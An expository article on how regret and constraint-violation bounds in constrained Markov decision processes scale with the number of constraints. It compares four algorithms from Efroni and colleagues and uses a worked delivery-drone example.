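# How regret and constraint-violation bounds in constrained reinforcement learning scale with the number of constraints

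## What do regret and violation measure when there are many constraints?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner sees a state, picks an action and collects a reward, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the learner must maximize reward while keeping each of m expected costs under a limit. A CMDP can model a self-driving car that has to stay on the road or a battery-powered transmitter that has to keep its queue short.

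Theorists judge a learning algorithm for CMDPs by proven bounds on its lost reward, its excess costs, and the amount of data it needs. These bounds grow at very different rates with the number of constraints, m. For learners that can query a simulator, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) proves a bound that grows with m cubed when the final policy may not exceed any limit. It also quotes an earlier bound by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, for policies that may exceed each limit slightly, in which m appears only inside a logarithm. The rates in the literature differ partly because researchers measure different things, so it helps to define the measures before comparing rates.

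### The model, with three neighbours

In the episodic version of the problem the learner plays K episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Write $V_r^\pi$ for the expected total reward of π in one episode and $V_{c_i}^\pi$ for its expected total of the i-th cost, with every single reward and cost between 0 and 1. The task is

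$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_i}^\pi \le \alpha_i \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,m.$$

The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities or the average rewards and costs, so it has to estimate them from what it observes. Some papers use constraint rewards that must stay above a threshold, which only flips the sign. Others drop the episodes and discount future rewards by a factor γ per step, in which case $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of H.

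Suppose a depot sends out ten delivery drones a day. Each drone can fly straight over one of three houses, which earns a reward of 1 and exposes that household to one unit of noise, or take a longer route over fields, which earns 1/2 and disturbs nobody. Each household has a limit of two units a day on average. Each day is an episode with H = 10 steps, one per drone, and m = 3 constraints, one per household. The best plan within the limits sends two drones over each house and four over the fields, for a reward of 6 + 2 = 8.

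If the limit were 2.5 units, no fixed timetable would be optimal, because the operator would have to randomise between two and three flights over each house. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random, and that backward induction, the usual way to solve an MDP, may not work once there are constraints.

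Linear programming does work. Its variables are the occupancy measures $q_h(s,a)$, the probability that the learner is in state s at step h and takes action a. Added up over the steps, they are expected visit counts. Since expected reward and expected cost are both linear in q, the CMDP becomes

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_{i,h}(s,a) \le \alpha_i \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,m,$$

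$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } h \ge 2,$$

together with a condition that fixes the starting state. The last line is bookkeeping: the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there. To recover the policy, divide $q_h(s,a)$ by the total for state s at step h.

Each constraint is one row of this program. Adding a constraint restricts the possible q by one more linear inequality and leaves the SAH variables and the flow equations unchanged. For the depot, with $x_i$ flights over house i and y over the fields, the program maximises $x_1+x_2+x_3+y/2$ subject to $x_i \le 2$ and a total of ten flights. A fourth house would add one variable for its new route and one row for its new limit.

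### Prices and slack

Many algorithms avoid the linear program, which gets expensive when there are many states, and work with the Lagrangian instead:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i \left(V_{c_i}^\pi - \alpha_i\right), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

The vector λ holds one multiplier per constraint, in units of reward per unit of cost. Fixing the multipliers reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP with a single weighted reward. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy for the current multipliers and updating them, raising the multiplier for any cost that exceeded its limit and lowering the others.

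Strong duality justifies this. It means that $\max_\pi \min_\lambda L$ equals $\min_\lambda \max_\pi L$, so with the right multipliers, the maximum of $L$ over policies equals the constrained optimum. In the depot example, the right multiplier is 1/2 for each household. A direct flight then contributes 1 − 1/2, the same as a flight over the fields. Ten flights contribute 5 and the three allowances add 3 × 1/2 × 2 = 3, for a total of 8, which is the constrained optimum. But every other plan also scores 8, including the one that sends all ten drones over the first house. The right multipliers therefore give the optimal value but don't identify an optimal policy, which helps explain why primal-dual methods tend to oscillate around the solution.

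The other quantity that appears all over this literature is the Slater slack, the largest margin by which some one policy satisfies all m constraints at once. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, write it as a maximum over policies of a minimum over constraints:

$$\zeta = \max_\pi \min_{i} \left(\alpha_i - V_{c_i}^\pi\right).$$

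(They use the letter ρ, which Efroni and colleagues use for the reward lost by following a strictly safe policy, divided by that policy's margin.) For the depot, ζ is 2 because the operator can send every drone over the fields.

New constraints can shrink the slack. Suppose somebody moves in under the field route, with a limit of eight units a day. The best plan sends only four drones that way, so neither the plan nor its reward changes. But the all-fields plan now breaks the new limit. The safest remaining plan sends one flight over each house and seven over the fields, which leaves a margin of 1, half the previous slack.

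That matters because the slack has a price of its own. For a single constraint that the final policy must satisfy exactly, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove upper and lower bounds on the number of samples that both grow as $1/\zeta^2$, so half the slack means four times the data. Somebody who plotted difficulty against m could easily mistake this for an effect of the number of constraints. A fair comparison in m has to hold ζ fixed. (Whether λ itself gets longer as m grows is a separate matter.)

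### What counts as a loss over many episodes

Over K episodes the learner plays policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. Its regret is the reward it loses relative to the best policy that satisfies the constraints, whose value is $V_r^*$:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^K \left(V_r^* - V_r^{\pi_k}\right).$$

For a single constraint i there are two ways to add up the excess, with $[x]_+$ short for $\max\{x,0\}$:

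$$\text{weak:}\ \sum_{k=1}^K \left(V_{c_i}^{\pi_k}-\alpha_i\right), \qquad \text{strong:}\ \sum_{k=1}^K \left[V_{c_i}^{\pi_k}-\alpha_i\right]_+ .$$

Weak violation adds up the signed violations of a constraint, so an episode well below the limit can offset one above it. Strong violation counts only the episodes above the limit. Regret also has weak and strong forms, because a policy that violates the constraints can earn more than $V_r^*$ and contribute a negative term. Weak regret includes these negative terms, and strong regret drops them.

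Weak regret and weak violation can both be zero while strong regret and strong violation grow linearly with the number of days, K. This happens if the depot alternates between two plans. On odd days it sends all ten drones over the houses, spread evenly, for a reward of 10 and 3⅓ units of noise per household. On even days it sends only two over the houses, for a reward of 6 and ⅔ of a unit per household. The average reward is 8, which is the optimum, and the average noise per household is 2, which is the limit, so weak regret and weak violation are both zero when K is even. Strong violation counts the excess of 1⅓ units on each odd day, for a total of 2K/3 per household. Strong regret counts the shortfall of 2 on each even day, for a total of K.

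Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, describe this kind of alternation and report that primal-dual methods without extra regularisation do not achieve sublinear strong regret in their experiments. Whether this matters depends on the application. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, point out that a car cannot make up for an earlier crash by avoiding a later collision. For a monthly energy budget, however, the weak measure seems sensible. A bound on strong violation implies the same bound on weak violation, but the converse does not hold.

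### The worst-off household or the whole street

With m constraints there are m such totals, which can be combined into one number in different ways. Efroni and colleagues take the maximum over constraints for both the weak and the strong version. Müller and colleagues and *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also use the maximum. In the depot example, this is the total excess of the worst-off household. One could just as well add up the excesses of all the households.

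A third choice is in print too. Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, sum each cost over the episodes, keep the positive parts, and take the Euclidean length of the resulting vector. And Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, decline to choose. They keep a vector of m + 1 regrets, one for the reward and one for each cost, and show how to shrink some entries by letting others grow. (Their setting has no episodes, and they count the costs that the learner actually incurs, not the expected ones.)

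Apart from the vector, these choices correspond to three norms. For a vector v with m entries,

$$\|v\|_1 = \sum_i |v_i|, \qquad \|v\|_2 = \Big(\sum_i v_i^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i| .$$

| Vector (with x > 0) | ℓ1 norm (sum) | ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) | ℓ∞ norm (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one entry x, the rest 0 | x | x | x |
| m entries, all equal to x | m·x | √m·x | x |

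The largest violation among m constraints is at most the Euclidean norm of the violations, which is at most their sum, which is at most m times the largest. All three are equal when only one constraint is violated. They differ most when all m constraints are violated equally, in which case the Euclidean norm is √m times the largest violation and the sum is m times the largest.

Listing a CMDP's only constraint m times does not change the feasible policies, the optimum or the slack. If a learner exceeds the original constraint by v, its maximum violation is still v, but its Euclidean violation is √m·v and its summed violation is m·v. So on these problems, a bound on summed violation must grow linearly in m unless the learner never violates the constraint, while a bound on maximum violation need not grow. Part of the dependence on m in published bounds therefore comes from the choice of measure.

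If the depot instead disturbs each household on the street in turn, one per day and always by the same excess x, the summed violation after K days is K·x for any m, but the maximum is only K·x/m. A bound on the maximum can therefore improve as the street gets longer, even though the depot breaks some household's limit every day. The maximum is the right measure of harm to the worst-affected household, and the sum is the right measure of total harm.

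Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues define strong violation as a maximum over the constraints and prove a bound on it that is linear in m. Their proof first bounds the sum of the positive excesses over all m constraints, then uses the same bound for the maximum, which cannot exceed the sum. When the m constraints are copies of one constraint, the sum is m times the maximum, so dividing the bound on the sum by m gives a bound on the worst violation with no polynomial factor of m. The stated linear factor is therefore larger than necessary in at least this case.

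The choice of units can hide a factor of m as well as add one. Qiu and colleagues assume that the largest possible values of the m costs add up to at most 1, and the bound in their abstract does not contain m. But if each cost can reach 1, as in the depot example, meeting this assumption requires dividing every cost by m, and converting back to the original units multiplies the violation bound by m.

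The norms matter for a further reason, which is that proofs about primal-dual methods have to bound the product of the prices and the excesses, $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. There are two standard ways to do it:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i v_i \le \|\lambda\|_1 \|v\|_\infty \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i v_i \le \|\lambda\|_2 \|v\|_2 .$$

Suppose m = 100, one price is 1 and the rest are 0, and every constraint has an excess of 1. The product is 1, the left-hand bound is 1 and the right-hand bound is 10. If instead every price is 1 and only one constraint has an excess of 1, the product is still 1 and the right-hand bound is still 10, but the left-hand bound is 100. Which pairing gives the tighter bound therefore depends on whether the prices are concentrated or spread out. The size of the set of prices that an algorithm searches also depends on the norm. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) cap each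 price in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, and the Euclidean size of the resulting box contains a factor of √m even though the caps do not.

### From regret to a number of samples

Regret and violation suit a learner whose mistakes count while it learns. If only the final product matters, the natural measure is sample complexity, the number of samples or episodes that the learner needs before it can return a good policy. "Good" has two meanings. Under relaxed feasibility the returned policy $\hat\pi$ must come within ε of the optimal reward and may exceed each limit by up to ε:

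$$V_r^{\hat\pi} \ge V_r^* - \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad V_{c_i}^{\hat\pi} \le \alpha_i + \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i.$$

Strict feasibility keeps the same reward condition but removes the second ε, so the policy cannot violate any constraint. One way to achieve this is to aim for slightly tighter limits than the true ones, and the slack ζ determines how much they can be tightened.

The relaxed definition allows each constraint to be violated by up to ε, so it bounds the maximum violation. With m copies of one constraint, the sum of the violations could reach mε. One simple way to keep the sum below ε is to set each constraint's tolerance to ε/m. Since the number of samples typically grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, this would require m² times as many samples.

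A regret bound can be converted into a sample bound using the mixture policy, which picks one of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ at random and plays it. Its expected reward and costs are the averages over the K episodes. If regret and maximum violation are both at most $C\sqrt K$, the mixture's reward is at most $C/\sqrt K$ below the optimum, and each cost is at most $C/\sqrt K$ over its limit. Both gaps are at most ε once K reaches $C^2/\varepsilon^2$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also uses the mixture policy for this conversion and, for relaxed feasibility, obtains a sample bound of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithms, the same order as the lower bound for MDPs with no constraints.

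Because C is squared in the sample bound, a factor of √m in the regret bound becomes m, and a factor of m becomes m². Two papers can therefore report different powers of m for the same underlying dependence.

A bound on weak violation is enough for this conversion, because the average also lets safe and unsafe episodes offset each other. In the alternating depot, a coin toss between the noisy policy and the quiet one is optimal and feasible on average, but neither policy alone is both. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures because the guarantee holds only on average over the random draw, and any single policy in the set may break the constraints badly. The learner also has to store all K policies.

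### Problem, algorithm or proof

Once the measure is fixed, a factor of m in a bound can still have three different origins.

A problem-level dependence is one that no algorithm can avoid, such as the $1/\zeta^2$ in the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues. An algorithm-level dependence is a real property of one algorithm that another algorithm avoids. The cancellations in weak regret are an example. Müller and colleagues attribute them to oscillation of the underlying method rather than to a weak analysis, and the linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues have strong guarantees for the same task. A proof-level dependence disappears with a better proof for the same algorithm. For example, earlier analyses of dual descent, which solves a new MDP almost exactly each time the multipliers change, assumed that the starting distribution gives every state positive probability. Lu and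 colleagues prove convergence without that assumption.

The same classification applies to m, although none of these examples concerns it. A factor of m in an upper bound could come from the problem, the algorithm or the proof, and the bound alone is not evidence for any one of them. A lower bound that grows with m would show that the factor comes from the problem. Showing that it comes from the algorithm requires an instance on which that algorithm gets worse as constraints are added, and a second algorithm that does not. If a better proof removes the factor for the same algorithm, the factor came from the original proof.

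Whether a factor of m is problem-level can also depend on how violation is measured. If a problem has m copies of one constraint, any learner that violates the constraint violates every copy by the same amount. Its summed violation is therefore m times what it would be with a single copy, and this factor is problem-level. The same learner's maximum violation on the same problem has no factor of m, because it equals the violation of a single copy.

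## How do four algorithms for the same problem compare as constraints are added?

Efroni and colleagues analyse four algorithms on one model, the episodic CMDP, with the same kind of estimates throughout, which removes most of the differences that make bounds from separate papers hard to compare. Two of the algorithms plan with linear programs and two use multipliers. (Their main objective is a cost to minimise, which only flips a sign.)

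### One episode of each algorithm

All four algorithms begin an episode in the same way. For each state, action and step, the learner has a visit count and averages of the reward, each of the m costs, and how often each next state followed. It puts a confidence interval around every average, narrower where it has more visits, and then uses the high end for rewards and the low end for costs. This approach, known as optimism, makes rarely tried actions look attractive, so the learner tries them and finds out how good they are. The algorithms differ in how they handle the constraints and the unknown transition probabilities.

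OptCMDP picks a policy and a transition model together. It searches every policy and every model inside the intervals for the highest optimistic reward, subject to all m optimistic costs staying within their limits. Since the model is now a variable too, the occupancy measures $q_h(s,a)$ no longer give a linear program. A larger set of variables does:

$$z_h(s,a,s') = q_h(s,a)\, p_h(s' \mid s,a),$$

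the probability of being in s at step h, taking action a and arriving in s'. The rewards, costs and flow equations are linear in z. So is the condition that each transition probability lies within its width β of the observed average $\bar p$:

$$\Big| z_h(s,a,s') - \bar p_h(s' \mid s,a) \sum_x z_h(s,a,x) \Big| \le \beta_h(s,a,s') \sum_x z_h(s,a,x).$$

The learner solves this program, recovers the policy by division, plays it for H steps and updates its counts. As long as the intervals contain the true values, the program has a feasible solution, namely the true model paired with any policy that satisfies the constraints.

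OptCMDP-bonus plans using only the average model $\bar p$. To stay optimistic, it adds a bonus to each reward and subtracts one from each cost. The bonus accounts for uncertainty in the reward or cost itself and for the error that wrong next-state probabilities could cause in the totals over the rest of the episode. The planning problem is then an ordinary linear program in the SAH occupancy measures, with one constraint for each of the m cost limits.

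OptDual-CMDP has no rows for the limits. It keeps a multiplier for each constraint, starting from zero, and in each episode it

1. forms a single reward, the optimistic reward minus the optimistic costs weighted by the multipliers;
2. finds the best policy for that reward, together with the most favourable plausible transition model, by backward induction;
3. plays the policy and updates the counts;
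4. moves each multiplier in proportion to the excess $\tilde V_{c_i}^{\pi_k} - \alpha_i$ that it expects under the optimistic model.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write the last step and its step size η as

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \big[\lambda_i + \eta\,(\tilde V_{c_i}^{\pi_k} - \alpha_i)\big]_+, \qquad \eta = \frac{\rho}{H\sqrt{mK}},$$

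where ρ is a constant of the problem, defined below. So m already appears in the algorithm, before anybody proves a bound.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes both the policy and the multipliers gradually. Like OptCMDP-bonus, it uses the average model with bonuses. It scores each action under the current policy and multipliers by dynamic programming, then uses a mirror-descent step to shift probability towards the actions with better scores, without solving for the best policy. It again updates the multipliers with a projected gradient step based on the excesses.

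### The bounds and the constant ρ

Write $\mathcal N$ for the largest number of next states that can follow any one state and action, so that $\mathcal N \le S$. With high probability, the four algorithms have these guarantees, up to logarithms and terms that don't grow with K:

| Algorithm | Regret | Maximum violation | Type of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4 K}$ | $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4 K}$ | strong |
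| OptCMDP-bonus | $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4 K}$ | $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4 K}$ | strong |
| OptDual-CMDP | $\sqrt{(S\mathcal N H^2 + \rho^2 m)H^2K}$ | $(1+\tfrac1\rho)\sqrt{m\,S\mathcal N H^4K}$ | weak |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | $\sqrt{(S\mathcal N H^2 + \rho^2 m^2H^2)H^2K}$ | $(1+\tfrac1\rho)\sqrt{m\,S\mathcal N H^4K} + m\sqrt{H^4K}$ | weak |

The linear-programming methods have bounds with no polynomial factor of m, and they give the strong guarantee, in which slack in one episode can't cancel a violation in another. In each episode, their plan satisfies every constraint under the optimistic model, so the true violation is at most that episode's estimation error. The multiplier methods don't enforce the constraints in any single episode.

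The √m in the dual method comes from the Euclidean length of the vector of m excesses. The factor of m in the primal-dual method comes from its policy update, which handles a weighted sum of m costs.

The term that doesn't grow with K is much larger for OptCMDP-bonus than for OptCMDP. In the dual method's violation bound, this term has its own factor of √m.

The constant ρ compares a strictly safe policy $\bar\pi$ with the optimum:

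$$\rho = \frac{V_r^* - V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\min_i\left(\alpha_i - V_{c_i}^{\bar\pi}\right)}.$$

ρ is the reward that $\bar\pi$ gives up per unit of margin. If $\bar\pi$ is the policy with the largest margin, that margin is the Slater slack ζ, and ρ is at most H/ζ because no policy can lose more than H in an episode. In the depot with three houses, the all-fields plan gives up 3 units of reward for a margin of 2, so ρ = 3/2, well under H/ζ = 5. The three optimal multipliers of 1/2 also add up to 3/2. This is consistent with the appendix of Efroni and colleagues, where they show that, in general, ρ is an upper bound on the sum of the optimal multipliers.

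A large ρ raises the regret bounds, and a small ρ raises the violation bounds through the factor 1/ρ. A strictly safe policy that is also optimal has ρ = 0. The step size is then zero, so the multipliers stay at zero and the constraints have no effect on the dual method. The violation bound is infinite in that case, which is consistent with this behavior, but it would be unwise to use the smallest available ρ. The comparison below holds both ρ and the slack fixed.

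Much of the difference between the algorithms disappears when there is only one constraint. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies that case, and its comparison table lists the same rate, $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, for the regret and violation of all four algorithms. The table therefore gives no basis for choosing among them for a problem with a hundred constraints. It also omits ρ and the distinction between strong and weak, and replaces $\mathcal N$ with $S^2A$, although $\mathcal N$ as Efroni and colleagues define it cannot exceed S.

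However, that extra A is partly justified. Müller and colleagues redo the estimation step and get $\sqrt{S\mathcal N A H^4K}$, which includes the number of actions A. A lemma in the appendix of Efroni and colleagues also has the factor A, but their leading terms omit it. It is probably safer to read all four bounds with A in the estimation term. This doesn't change any power of m, but it moves the point at which the m-dependent terms dominate.

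### The logarithm in the confidence widths

As printed, the bounds for the two linear-programming methods do not contain m, the number of constraints. They are written in Õ notation, which drops logarithmic factors, but the paper's definition of Õ does not list m among the quantities whose logarithms it drops. Taken literally, then, the bounds do not grow even logarithmically with m.

They aren't quite. For a state and action that the learner has visited n times at a given step, the confidence interval around an average reward or cost has a width proportional to

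$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(6SAH(m+1)K/\delta\right)}{n}},$$

where δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. The m + 1 counts the reward and the m costs. With more quantities to estimate, each estimate must be right with a slightly higher probability, and a slightly wider interval is enough for that. All four algorithms use these widths, so all four bounds hide a factor of at most about √log m.

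With S = 20 states, A = 5 actions, H = 10 steps, K = 1,000,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 26.2 for one constraint and 32.4 for a thousand. The intervals around the costs are therefore about 11% wider with a thousand constraints than with one.

### How fast the terms grow

The next table shows how much each m-dependent term in the bounds grows relative to its value at m = 1, with S, A, H, K, δ and ρ fixed. The first row uses the sizes just given, but the other rows hold for any sizes.

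| Term | Where it appears | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| width of a cost interval | all four algorithms | 1 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| $\rho\sqrt{mH^2K}$ | OptDual-CMDP, regret | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| $(1+\tfrac1\rho)\sqrt{m\,S\mathcal N H^4K}$ | both multiplier methods, violation | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| $\rho m\sqrt{H^4K}$ | OptPrimalDual-CMDP, regret | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
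| $m\sqrt{H^4K}$ | OptPrimalDual-CMDP, violation | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A term that grows quickly may still be too small to matter. Each regret bound for the multiplier methods also contains the estimation term $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}$, which is the whole of the linear-programming bound and has no polynomial factor of m. In the dual method it remains the larger term while

$$m < \frac{S\mathcal N H^2}{\rho^2},$$

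and in the primal-dual method while

$$m < \frac{\sqrt{S\mathcal N}}{\rho}.$$

With S = 20, $\mathcal N$ = 5, H = 10 and ρ = 1, the first threshold is 10,000 constraints and the second is 10. (Including the missing factor A = 5 raises them to 50,000 and 22.) At 1,000 constraints, ignoring logarithms, the dual method's regret bound is 5% above the linear-programming bound, while the primal-dual bound is 100 times the linear-programming bound.

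The thresholds are sensitive to ρ. If ρ takes its largest possible value, H/ζ, they become $S\mathcal N\zeta^2$ for the dual method and $\sqrt{S\mathcal N}\,\zeta/H$ for the primal-dual method. In the same example with a slack of ζ = 1, these equal 100 constraints and 1 constraint. A problem with little slack can therefore reach the m-dependent regime with only a few constraints.

The violation bounds grow from the first constraint, because every term in them contains m. At ρ = 1 and a thousand constraints, the dual method's violation bound is about 63 times the linear-programming bound, and the primal-dual method's is about 163 times. In the primal-dual method's violation bound, the linear term exceeds the √m term only beyond $(1+1/\rho)^2 S\mathcal N$ constraints, which is 400 here. So for moderate m, the dual and primal-dual methods have fairly similar violation bounds, even though their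 regret bounds are very different.

### A depot with one real limit

These are only upper bounds, but a small example shows that the dual method itself can get worse as constraints are added. In the example, a depot has ten drones, there is only one house, the noise limit is two units, and the operator already knows every reward and cost. The best plan sends two drones over the house and eight over the fields, for a reward of 2 + 4 = 6. The all-fields plan earns 1 unit less reward and has a margin of 2, so ρ = 1/2.

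We now add m − 1 idle constraints, each of which sets a limit of two units on a cost that is always zero. They leave the feasible policies, the optimum, the slack and ρ unchanged, but the step size becomes $\eta = 1/(20\sqrt{mK})$.

The dual method starts with a multiplier of zero and sends all ten drones over the house. This exceeds the limit by 8 each day, so the multiplier rises by 8η a day. The flights continue until the multiplier passes 1/2, which takes about $1.25\sqrt{mK}$ days and brings the total excess to about $10\sqrt{mK}$. The method then settles into a cycle of one day over the house and four days over the fields. The four days at 2 below the limit offset the one day at 8 above it, so the total excess stays roughly constant.

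Over K = 10,000 days with no idle constraints, the household has about 125 noisy days in the first phase, and the weak violation is about 1,000 units. With 99 idle constraints, the first phase lasts about 1,250 days and the weak violation is about 10,000 units. OptCMDP, given the same knowledge, sends two drones over the house from the first day and never exceeds the limit, however many idle constraints there are.

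On this instance, the dual method's violation does grow as √m with its prescribed step size. OptCMDP avoids this growth, so it isn't inherent to the problem. Removing m from the step size would also avoid it here, although one example can't show that this works in general. The regret bound doesn't help detect this growth, because the noisy days earn 10 instead of 6 and the weak regret is negative.

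### Cancellation is a separate matter

The two families of algorithms in the table of bounds differ in whether their guarantees are strong or weak and in whether their bounds grow logarithmically or polynomially with m. These are two distinct differences rather than a single defect of multiplier methods.

The dual method has the weaker type of regret because multiplier methods oscillate around the solution. Efroni and colleagues remark, after their theorem on the method, that this is not an artifact of the analysis. Müller and colleagues add that the oscillation occurs even when the problem is fully known, so better estimates would not prevent it.

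The plan for the one-house depot oscillates even when m = 1 and there are no idle constraints. Unless the multiplier is exactly 1/2, the best plan for its current value sends either all ten drones over the house or none. After the first phase, each five-day cycle therefore adds 8 to strong violation and 4 to strong regret. A sharper analysis of the √m terms would not remove this growth.

The remark about cancellation also doesn't show whether the factors of m are necessary, because it concerns the kind of sum the theorem can control, and either kind could depend on m logarithmically or polynomially. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether multiplier methods can have strong guarantees. Müller and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2023 with an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic penalty to the planning problem. Its strong regret and strong violation depend on m only through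 logarithms, but the learner needs a strictly safe policy in advance. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) analyses a primal-dual method that also has strong guarantees, but with constants that grow polynomially with m.

### The price of the linear programs

The linear-programming methods have better bounds on both regret and constraint violation. The reason to use the other methods is that they need less computation. In every episode, OptCMDP has to solve a program with on the order of S²AH variables and constraints, and OptCMDP-bonus has to solve one with on the order of SAH. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is about 20,000 for OptCMDP and 1,000 for OptCMDP-bonus. With 1,000 states and the same actions and steps, it is about 50 million and 50,000.

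Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues credit Efroni and colleagues with the first algorithm that has sublinear strong regret and strong violation, but call it highly inefficient because it relies on linear programming. This criticism seems fair for OptCMDP on problems of any realistic size. It seems less fair for OptCMDP-bonus, whose linear program is smaller by a factor of S and whose bounds are worse than OptCMDP's only in a term that doesn't grow with K.

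Each constraint adds little computation to the linear program, since it is only one row among thousands or millions. Most of the computation comes from the states, so linear programming best suits problems with few states and many constraints.

The multiplier methods, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, replace the linear program with dynamic programming, which works backwards through the H steps of the episode. Each extra constraint adds one cost to the weighted sum and one multiplier to update. OptPrimalDual-CMDP needs less computation because it evaluates a policy in a single model, whereas OptDual-CMDP also has to search for the most favourable transition probabilities at each state and action.

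The augmented Lagrangian method also avoids linear programs, but its quadratic penalty makes one pass of dynamic programming insufficient. The learner instead solves a series of MDPs in each episode, and the proven bound on their number is proportional to m. The bound on the method's running time therefore has a polynomial factor in m that its regret bound lacks.

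## Why does estimating many costs add only a logarithm?

The four algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analyse all estimate m unknown costs, but m enters their confidence widths only through a logarithm. The logarithm comes from combining a concentration inequality for a single average with a union bound over all the averages. The derivation also shows when the logarithm disappears and when a power of m can return.

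### From one average to a million

Take one state, one action, one step of the episode and one cost. On each visit the learner observes a number between 0 and 1 whose true mean is c, and after n visits it has an average $\bar c$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\left(|\bar c - c| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ′ and solving for ε gives a width of

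$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2n}},$$

which is the one Stradi and colleagues use for a single cost. With δ′ = 0.05 and 100 visits it is about 0.14.

The learner needs all its intervals to be right at once. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, each with m costs. The number of visits also varies, and it can take any value from 1 to K, because an episode contains each step only once. That makes SAHKm averages in all. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so it is enough to allow each one δ/(SAHKm). The width becomes

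$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAHKm/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAHK/\delta) + \ln m}{2n}}.$$

The union bound covers every visit count n because Hoeffding's inequality requires n to be fixed in advance, whereas the learner chooses where to go next based partly on the costs it has already seen. We can treat the costs for each combination as a list of K values drawn beforehand, with each visit revealing the next value. The average after n visits is then the average of the first n values, whatever policy the learner followed. A bound that holds for all K values of n therefore holds in all K episodes.

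With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10, K = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these values. The last column shows how many visits to a given state and action at a given step are needed to bring the width down to 0.1.

| m | ln(2SAHKm/δ) | Width relative to m = 1 | Visits for a width of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1 | 1 | 1,106 |
| 10 | 24.4 | 1.05 | 1,221 |
| 100 | 26.7 | 1.10 | 1,336 |
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 1.15 | 1,451 |
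| 1,000,000 | 35.9 | 1.27 | 1,797 |

A thousand constraints widen the intervals by about 15% more than one does, because most of the logarithm comes from other terms. A single average needs ln(2/δ) = 3.7, and covering every state, action, step and visit count adds 18.4. Going from one cost to a thousand adds another 6.9. (The 11% given earlier for the four algorithms assumed ten times as many episodes and counted the reward as one more quantity to estimate.)

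The intervals that Efroni and colleagues use are about twice as wide, but they grow with m in the same way.

The union bound gives a logarithm only if large errors become unlikely fast enough, because it divides the permitted failure probability by m. In Hoeffding's inequality, the probability falls exponentially with $n\varepsilon^2$, so dividing it by m adds only ln m to the required exponent. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a probability of at most $1/(4n\varepsilon^2)$, and the same union bound would then give widths that grow as √m. The logarithm therefore relies on the assumption that each cost lies between 0 and 1, or on some other condition that makes extreme values very rare.

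The costs need not be independent of each other, because the union bound holds for any events, however closely related. In the depot example, if the wind carries one drone's noise to all three houses, the three readings rise and fall together, and the bound is still valid. Hoeffding's inequality does require independence, but only between successive readings of the same cost at the same state, action and step.

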